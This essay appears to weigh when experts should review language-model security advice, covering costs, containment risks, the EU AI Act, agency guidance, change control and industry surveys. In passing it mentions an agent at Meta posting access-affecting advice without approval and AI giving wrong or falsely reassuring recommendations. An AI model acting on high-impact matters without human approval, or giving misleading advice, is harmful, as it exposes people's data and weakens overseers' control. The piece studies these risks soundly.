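The expert should read the advisory before the assistant's answer, which saves time and reduces the risk of anchoring. If the vendor gives clear instructions, the team may not need the assistant's advice. The UK's NCSC advises organisations to patch immediately when attackers are exploiting a critical flaw, particularly on internet-facing systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. That advice applies to the vendor's patch, not to an unchecked workaround from a model.

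The company also needs a plan for when the expert doesn't answer the phone. After, say, 15 minutes, the administrator should call a named deputy. If the deputy is also unavailable, the administrator should keep the containment in place and follow the vendor's published instructions, if there are any. According to TechTarget's *What CISA's new remediation directive means for CISOs*, Theresa Lanowitz of the research firm Omdia recommends settling such questions beforehand with a responsibility matrix, which lists who finds flaws, who installs fixes, and who approves them.

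Once the fix is in place, a reviewer who did not take part in the short check should complete the remaining steps of the full review within a day or two. The most urgent step is to look for signs that an attacker got in before the fix. CISA requires this step for certain flaws, and New Zealand's NCSC, in *Frontier AI* (2026), tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in. The reviewer should also look for missed follow-up steps, such as ending sessions that an attacker may have stolen.

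An emergency approval should expire unless a full review confirms it. Otherwise a temporary exception, such as letting one supplier bypass the firewall, may still be in place a year later.

Sometimes no patch exists yet. Mosk cites a finding that previously unknown flaws stay unpatched for a median of nine days after someone detects attacks on them. The company may then need a containment measure it can tolerate for more than a week, such as allowing remote access only from company laptops. An expert should review that measure as carefully as a patch.

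### When containment does harm

Containment that is easy to undo technically may still cause irreversible harm to people who depend on the system. Suppose a hospital closes its remote-access gateway at night, when the only radiologist on duty reads scans from home. An administrator can reopen the gateway in seconds, but by then a patient with a suspected stroke may have waited an hour for a diagnosis.

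The same comparison of losses applies, although some losses are hard to measure in money. Four hours without remote access may cost an office much less than the $7,500 in the example, but in a hospital it could delay urgent treatment. The staff who understand that danger may not be the ones who run the network, so a senior clinician should help decide, before an emergency, which connections the hospital can cut and for how long.

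In a chemical plant, disconnecting a controller from the operators' screens may stop an intruder from sending commands, but it may also stop the operators from seeing a rising temperature. Shutting down the process isn't necessarily safer, because some processes need power, cooling or a fixed sequence of steps to stop without damage. The plant's process engineer should decide which containment steps are safe, since a security expert may know the controller's software without knowing what the controller does to a tank.

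Narrower measures can often reduce both dangers. The hospital could block all outside traffic except the radiologist's known connection and have someone watch that connection. The plant could cut the link between its office network and its control network while leaving the operators' screens connected. Both organisations should rehearse these steps at a quiet time, because a network diagram may not show that the alarm system uses the link they plan to cut.

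When every available form of containment is dangerous, the person responsible for the patients or the plant should decide what to do, with advice from the security expert. They may keep the system running with extra monitoring until a planned stop. Similarly, the UK's NCSC tells organisations to install updates by default but makes an exception for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs. Any such exception needs an expiry date because the flaw remains unfixed.

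### Too few experts

A company may find that review is worthwhile and still have nobody to do it. Hammar and colleagues cite an estimate of a global shortage of more than four million security experts. That estimate is little help in judging whether a particular company can find someone who knows its firewall, but demand for that person's time is rising. By June 2026, the organisations in Mosk's study were publishing more than four times their 2025 monthly average of flaws. The UK's NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*.

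When experts are scarce, the $600 fee understates the cost of their time. Suppose an expert has four hours left this week. Reviewing the gateway change would take all four hours and prevent an expected loss of $30,000. Four smaller changes would take an hour each to review, and each review would prevent an expected loss of $9,000, for a total of $36,000. The expert should review the smaller changes first, because reviewing the gateway change instead would cost the company that $36,000 of protection.

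This ranking sets only the order of reviews. If the gateway change could do serious harm, it should wait for another expert or until next week, with containment in place if necessary. If such changes regularly wait for weeks, the company needs more reviewers or fewer changes.

Small organisations are the least able to adjust. Erik Nost, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that typically only large agencies and companies have the resources to meet deadlines like CISA's. Lanowitz recommends that organisations without enough staff work with outside firms. A small company should sign a contract with such a firm before it needs help. The contract should state how quickly the firm will respond at night and allow it to see the company's settings.

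Companies that use the same product can share part of the cost of review. An industry association, or a supplier with 50 clients, could have one specialist check which release fixes a flaw and what that release breaks. If the check costs $600, each of the 50 clients pays $12. Each client still has to confirm its own version, settings and login methods, but a generalist with a good checklist can do much of that. However, a mistake in the shared check reaches all 50 clients.

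AI tools can prepare the evidence for a review, so experts can complete more reviews in the same number of hours. The UK's NCSC says that AI models accelerate the skills of security staff rather than replacing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*. A tool that collects the advisory, the installed version and the current settings might cut a four-hour review to two hours, but it would save no time if the expert then had to spend two hours checking its work.

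### Automated tests and staged rollouts

Other safeguards may prevent the same losses for less money. An automated test lowers the chance that wrong advice reaches a live system. A staged rollout, in which the company changes a few machines first and the rest later, limits the loss from a mistake. Both reduce the losses that expert review could still prevent.

Suppose an automated test in the invented example catches half the mistakes and never rejects good advice. Advice that passes has a 5.3% chance of being wrong, so review prevents an expected loss of about $15,800 instead of $30,000. If the change affects many laptops and a staged rollout also cuts the loss from a mistake to $50,000, review prevents only about $1,600. That is still more than the $600 fee, but at a daily risk of 1%, review is worth a delay of only a little over two hours.

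Review is worth even less if the expert tends to miss the same mistakes as the automated test. If the expert caught as few of the remaining mistakes as Anthropic's testers did (six of 116), review after the test would prevent about $1,400 in losses instead of $15,800. An expert who has the advisory should catch more.

Tests and staged rollouts protect much less against mistakes that nobody notices, such as an access policy that lets former employees back in. The loss from such a mistake stays at $500,000, so review keeps most of its value. A test could catch this mistake by trying to log in with a former employee's account, but only if someone thinks of that test.

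| Safeguard | Works well for | Works badly for |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test | Known failures that recur, such as a broken login page | Problems that nobody wrote a test for |
| Digital twin | Changes that would be dangerous to try on the live system | Anything missing from the copy |
| Staged rollout | Visible faults on many similar machines | Hidden faults, and systems with only one machine |
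| Saved settings and a tested rollback | Outages | Stolen data and lost evidence |
| Expert review | Missing steps, and advice that doesn't fit the company | High volumes of similar, minor changes |

A staged rollout also causes delay. If the company waits two days before updating the remaining laptops, they stay vulnerable for those two days. If attackers are using the flaw, it may be better to update the most exposed machines in the first stage, even though they are usually the ones the company least wants to break.

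For routine changes with visible faults, a company should therefore build the tests and the staged rollout first and send only unusual cases to an expert. An expert may add more by designing those tests than by reviewing changes one by one. If the expert spends a day writing a test for former employees' accounts, the test protects every later policy change, not just those the expert could have reviewed that day.

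Expert review remains the better safeguard for changing a single gateway or an industrial controller, or for wiping a compromised machine, because the company cannot try the change on a few units first. Testing on a spare device or a digital twin helps, but someone still has to judge whether it resembles the real system closely enough.

### Rare disasters

One argument for review that does not depend on expected cost is that a company should give rare disasters more weight than their probability suggests. A company that loses $20,000 on a bad change can make up for it with a thousand good ones, but a company that goes bankrupt has no later changes to offset the loss.

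The owners may also give such disasters too little weight. Suppose advice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $20 million of harm, mostly to customers, and the company has $3 million in assets. A review that catches 60% of harmful advice prevents $1,200 of expected loss in total, but only $180 of that would fall on the owners, because they cannot lose more than the company's $3 million. A $600 review is therefore worth its cost overall, but not to the owners.

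Mistakes that happen together need extra weight for a similar reason. If an IT supplier applies the same wrong advice to 200 clients, all 200 may call for help on the same morning. The supplier might easily handle 200 separate failures over five years but be unable to handle them all in one day.

However, delay can also cause disasters. While a fix waits for review, attackers may exploit the flaw and bankrupt the company. Giving disasters extra weight therefore favours review only when wrong advice is more likely than waiting to cause one. There must also be a plausible way for the disaster to happen. Otherwise the company would end up reviewing everything, because someone can imagine any change leading to disaster.

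### Consent

Another argument for review is that the people at risk never agreed to take that risk. A clinic saves $600 by skipping a review, but its patients lose their privacy if the advice exposes their records. Even if skipping the review lowers total expected costs, the patients can object that they carry the risk while the clinic keeps the savings.

This is a good reason to count all the patients' losses, including those they could never claim compensation for. It is a weaker reason to have the advice reviewed, because the patients didn't agree to the risks of delay either. If attackers are already using the flaw, the patients might well prefer a quick fix. The clinic can't ask each of them, so it should make the choice it could defend to them if either risk came true.

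A user's consent can also be a reason not to require review. A home user who understands that resetting a phone will erase their photos may choose to do it without consulting anyone. The person who accepted the loss is the one who bears it, so an assistant that withheld the instructions would be overriding their choice. This reasoning fails if the user hasn't understood the risk, or if the phone also holds the only evidence of someone else's abuse.

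### Accountability

People also argue for review because someone must be accountable for a decision that harms others. A language model cannot be dismissed or sued, and it cannot explain to a patient why the clinic took a risk. On this view, a person should approve serious changes even if the model makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer.

Accountability requires a named owner for every change, but that person doesn't always have to review it. For example, an IT manager can be answerable for a policy of installing browser updates automatically without looking at each one. If an update fails, the manager can explain why the policy was reasonable, what tests it included and how staff could reverse the update.

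When a decision depends on the particular case, a general policy is not enough to justify it. If a hospital cut off its radiologist during an attack, the patient's family would want to know who had weighed the patient's need for a scan against the danger to the network. "Our policy was to follow the assistant's advice" would not answer them. Someone has to weigh those risks before the hospital acts, either during the attack or in an emergency plan written beforehand.

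Making a reviewer accountable for a change can make matters worse if the company gives them no time to check it. The reviewer then takes the blame for mistakes they had little chance of catching, while the managers who set the workload avoid it. A company that wants a person to answer for a change has to give them the evidence, enough time to examine it, and the power to reject the change.

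## Who requires review, and what organisations do

The law rarely requires organisations to have an expert check a language model's security advice before they act on it. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight, but they do not cover most security advice. Several governments recommend human approval without requiring it, and model suppliers mostly limit their review rules to fields such as medicine and law. Change control covers more cases than any of these because it applies to a change regardless of who or what suggested it.

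| Type of rule | Does it reach security advice? | Who must review | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on high-risk AI | Rarely, and not before December 2027 | People with competence, training and authority | Fines |
| Government guidance on AI agents | Yes, if an agent gives the advice | "A human" | No direct penalty |
| Change control in US federal systems | Yes, once someone proposes a change | Reviewers the agency names, with skilled staff to analyse the effects | Failed audits, and possibly an order to stop using the system |
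| Model companies' usage policies | Not by name | Qualified professionals in certain fields | The company may close the account |
| An organisation's own rules | If the organisation decides so | Whoever it names | Whatever it decides |

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, a legal category for AI that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops such a system or sells it under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias.

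Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An expert reviewer needs much the same things, but also needs to see the actual system, which "support" may or may not include.

A deployer could arguably meet the Act's oversight requirement without checking each recommendation, by having a competent person examine a sample of answers and keep the power to switch the system off. The Act requires people to verify individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and not for security advice. Under paragraph 5 of *Article 14*, at least two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although national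 law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

Regulators may also struggle to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it remains hard to define when oversight is "effective", or when overseers understand a system's limits well enough. One practical test would be to plant known errors and measure how many the overseers catch, but the Act does not prescribe this.

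### The new dates

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

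A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Replacing an assistant's underlying language model might end this exemption, depending on whether regulators count it as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

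Once the rules apply, authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this lower limit to companies slightly above that size.

### Why most security advice falls outside the Act

Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. The use closest to computer security is AI as a "safety component" in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An assistant that helps a power company protect its network might seem to qualify.

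Recital 55, however, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the definition of safety components, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A recital explains a law's purpose and guides its interpretation, but is not itself binding.

The European Commission takes the same view in its draft guidelines. One of its examples of a system outside the high-risk category monitors an electricity grid's communication networks for intruders and alerts security staff. It also lists AI-based interactions with a technical user guide for network maintenance, which it considers to have no direct safety function. This is probably the closest example to an assistant that tells an administrator how to upgrade a NetScaler appliance. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, confirms that merely informational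 or supportive systems are excluded.

The Commission excludes a system that warns a grid's control centre of likely outages from the high-risk category, partly because the system cannot act and only gives the operator more options. This is sensible if the operator judges each warning competently. But once the system is excluded, Article 26 no longer requires the deployer to assign anyone competent to do so. The exclusion depends partly on a human check that these rules don't require.

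A system that only gives advice can still count as high-risk. The Commission's examples of high-risk AI include a tool that detects anomalies in grid data and supports decisions on matters such as shutdown procedures. The Commission excludes another tool that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. The descriptions are so similar that a provider would have trouble telling which one fits its product.

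A regulator could still argue that some security assistants are high-risk. Recital 55 covers only components used "solely" for cybersecurity, so it may not protect an assistant that also answers questions about running a plant. Under the Omnibus, AI systems also count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. Wrong advice about patching a water plant's controller could do that. The provider might reply that an assistant that only answers questions isn't a component of the plant.

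Most cases where a mistake would be serious remain outside the high-risk rules on any of these readings, including changes to an ordinary company's access policy or firewall and the wiping of an infected laptop. The definition of a safety component concerns the health and safety of people or property, whereas a mistake in any of these cases could expose thousands of people's records without putting anyone in physical danger.

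### EU duties that do apply

Article 4 of the AI Act, on AI literacy, has applied to all AI systems since February 2025. A company whose administrators use an assistant at work must therefore take measures to help them understand it. The Omnibus weakened this duty. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, but now they have to support its development, without guaranteeing that any individual reaches a particular level. Teaching administrators to check an assistant's answer against the vendor's advisory would be a good way to comply, but Article 4 does not require this check.

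EU data protection law also requires companies to protect personal data with appropriate security measures, wherever they get their technical advice. If a company exposes customers' records by following a model's wrong answer, a regulator can ask what checks it had in place. The company might then have to defend skipping a review, even though no rule specifically required one.

### What governments recommend

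The most relevant official guidance is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies including CISA, which announced it on 1 May (CISA, 2026). Under this guidance, organisations should stop agents from executing "high impact actions or outputs" without prior human approval.

The recommendation applies to advice because it covers "outputs". On a natural reading, the agent at Meta should not have posted an answer that could affect access to sensitive data until a person had approved it. However, the recommendation does not say what the approver needs to know, so a company could follow it by having an unqualified employee approve the advice.

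Other parts of the guidance are closer to expert review. The agencies recommend that AI agents show where the key parts of a response came from, and that organisations confirm critical points against multiple sources. They warn that an agent with access to documents may still answer from what its model learned in training, often without making this clear. They also recommend that agents stop and pass uncertain cases to human reviewers, which is a form of deferral.

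The agencies suggest having several AI agents approve moderately risky actions and adding a person for high-stakes ones. Extra agents add little protection if they all make the same mistake.

The guidance also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this would rule out using an agent to plan a change to an identity provider. The guidance mainly concerns systems that can act, so it largely doesn't cover a chatbot asked to plan the same change, even though following the chatbot's advice can do the same damage.

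An organisation that ignores the guidance faces no direct penalty. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that such documents could still establish duties of care, the standards a court uses to decide whether someone was negligent. If so, a company sued over a breach might have to explain why nobody approved the agent's advice. The article appeared within a week of the guidance, so this is a prediction about how courts might rule.

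For industrial equipment, the agencies refer readers to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA and its partners published in December 2025. The principles leave people responsible for safety and recommend keeping a human in the loop. They are relevant to advice about a plant's controllers, but they are voluntary.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks, also covers plain chatbots. The misinformation entry in its 2025 list for language model applications recommends checking answers against trusted external sources. It also recommends human fact-checking of critical or sensitive information, by reviewers trained not to rely too much on the model. Of the guidance described here, this comes closest to checking claims against primary sources, but OWASP cannot enforce it.

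### Change control already requires review

SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires people to review changes, although the requirement does not mention language models. Under control CM-3, an organisation decides which types of change need approval. It then reviews each proposed change of those types for its effects on security and privacy, and records its decision. Control CM-4 requires it to analyse those effects before making a change. NIST expects the people who do the analysis to have the necessary skills and technical expertise.

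Suppose an assistant advises a federal agency's administrator to open a port on a public server. If the agency controls that type of change, the administrator has to submit it for approval, as they would if the idea had come from a manual or a colleague. The reviewers would ask who could reach the port and what could go wrong. They do not need to know that a model was involved, although knowing might prompt them to ask for the vendor's documentation.

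US federal agencies must follow the catalogue. CM-4 is required for all their systems, and CM-3 only for those where a security failure would do at least moderate harm. An agency that skips a required control may fail an audit, and officials can withdraw the system's authorisation to operate. Private companies don't have to follow the catalogue unless a customer's contract requires it.

Change control starts only when someone proposes a change. If an assistant wrongly tells an administrator that a flaw doesn't affect an old appliance, the administrator proposes nothing and no reviewer sees the advice. The same happens when a model concludes that a suspicious login was harmless. Analysts in Microsoft's experiment missed far more attacks after seeing this kind of false reassurance, so a company should also require approval for a decision not to fix a serious flaw.

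A change request may look complete even when the advice behind it is wrong. Reviewers can approve a well-written form with a rollback plan without opening the advisory. Adding a field for the primary source and its revision date would make reviewers more likely to check the advisory, and it would work equally well for advice from people.

### What contracts with model companies cover

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict some high-risk uses of their models. The usage policy that Anthropic introduced in September 2025 lists high-risk fields, which include law, healthcare, insurance and finance. A professional qualified in the relevant field must review the model's output before anyone finalises or distributes it. This requirement covers consumer services but not business-to-business services, and computer security is not on the list of fields.

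OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Most administrators do not need a licence, so this rule has the same weakness as OpenAI's guidance on model behaviour. The policy also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, without human review. That might apply to an agent that reconfigures a power company's network. It is less likely to apply when an administrator reads an answer and decides what to do, even if the decision is hasty. Both companies revise their policies, so customers should check the version in force.

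A model company can suspend a customer that breaks its policy, but this does not compensate anyone whose data the customer has exposed. An organisation that buys a model is still responsible for how it uses it. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) that regulators and courts have consistently held the organisation that deploys an agent accountable for what it does. He adds that financial regulators are furthest ahead, and that UK regulators, through the senior managers regime, and Australia's APRA expect a named person to answer for AI outcomes. This expectation is not a requirement to review each decision.

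Contracts are more useful between a small company and its IT supplier. The company can require the supplier to name a qualified reviewer for serious changes, keep a record of the sources checked, and pay for the damage if it skips the review. The supplier may charge more for these duties, but it is better able than its client to judge what the assistant recommends.

### What organisations say they do

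Illumio's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, published in October 2026, suggests that many organisations now require human approval less often. According to Help Net Security, 70% let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and 32% let AI conduct security investigations without human oversight. An investigation can end in advice to do nothing, which change control would miss because there is no change to review.

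The survey's most relevant figure for security advice is that 35% of respondents reported a security risk from following AI recommendations. Cawley (2026) covered the survey for TechRadar in *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves*. A security risk could be anything from a minor misconfiguration to an open database, and the percentage does not show how many recommendations were sound. It also doesn't show whether review would have helped, because some organisations may have reviewed the bad advice and approved it.

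Illumio sells software that limits which systems can connect to one another, so it benefits when companies worry about what AI can access. Its respondents seem less convinced that such limits are needed. Only a quarter named explicit permissions for agents as one of their two main controls, while human oversight was among the most common choices. That preference seems inconsistent with the share who let AI investigate unsupervised, although the two answers may come from different organisations. Respondents were also less sure of their oversight when asked for details. While 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

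Security staff report similar problems with AI advice. In the 2026 survey by SANS, a security training organisation, two-thirds of practitioners said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than twenty times. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) gives the total sample as 536 IT and security professionals. People can report only the misdirection they noticed, so the true figures may be higher, though noticing a wrong answer sometimes means that checking worked.

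Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, advises staff to verify AI output "in proportion to what being wrong costs you". He says that practitioners are comfortable letting AI rank vulnerabilities but much less comfortable letting it confirm a real attack, and that most teams have no way to learn where their tools fail. He recommends running a new tool alongside existing work for long enough to find out. For example, before letting anyone rely on a security assistant, a company could compare the assistant's recommendations with the changes its engineers make.

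Surveys by other vendors differ on how often a person is involved. Darktrace, which sells AI security products, reports that 70% of security professionals say AI in their security operations centre can act only with human approval, while 14% let it take some action independently and 13% use it only for recommendations. *In AI We Trust?* (Griffeth), a survey by the cloud company Fastly, reports that a third of respondents said staff act without human review on at least half of the application security problems found by AI.

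These results may be consistent with Illumio's. An organisation may have given AI new powers over the past year and still require approval for fixes in its operations centre. "Acting on" a problem in the Fastly survey could mean anything from opening a ticket to changing live code. None of these percentages measures expert review, because clicking a button would count as human involvement in all three surveys.

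Nearly three-quarters of organisations in an O'Reilly survey of 209 security professionals had written rules for using AI, but fewer than half of respondents called those rules comprehensive, according to Help Net Security's *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (2026). In the same survey, 49% ranked staff trusting unchecked AI output among their main concerns.

The survey suggests that detailed rules may change behaviour. Where the policy was comprehensive, 17% of respondents said staff use of unapproved AI tools was widespread, compared with 35% where it was basic, which was little better than having no policy. Organisations that write thorough policies may also be more careful in other ways, so the policy may not have caused the difference. Still, a review rule can't work for advice from a tool the company doesn't know its staff are using, unless the check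 happens when the change enters the live system.

### The dispute over Amazon's approval rule

After Amazon's outages in March 2026, press reports claimed that the company had begun requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this, and outsiders cannot tell from these accounts what its engineers now have to do before making such a change.

A rule like the one in the reports would be appealing because a senior engineer is more likely to know the system and have the authority to stop a change. But a senior reviewer would have caught the outdated wiki page behind one of the outages only by comparing the advice with a current source. An engineer who had written the page years earlier might even have recognised the instruction and approved it.

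The rule would also be hard to apply. Engineers use AI to explain error messages, draft commands and search documentation, so "AI-assisted" could describe almost every change or only those where someone admits to using a tool. Reviewing every such change would overload senior engineers, and relying on admissions would encourage people to hide their use of AI. Basing review on what a mistake could damage avoids both problems and also catches bad advice that engineers get from one another.
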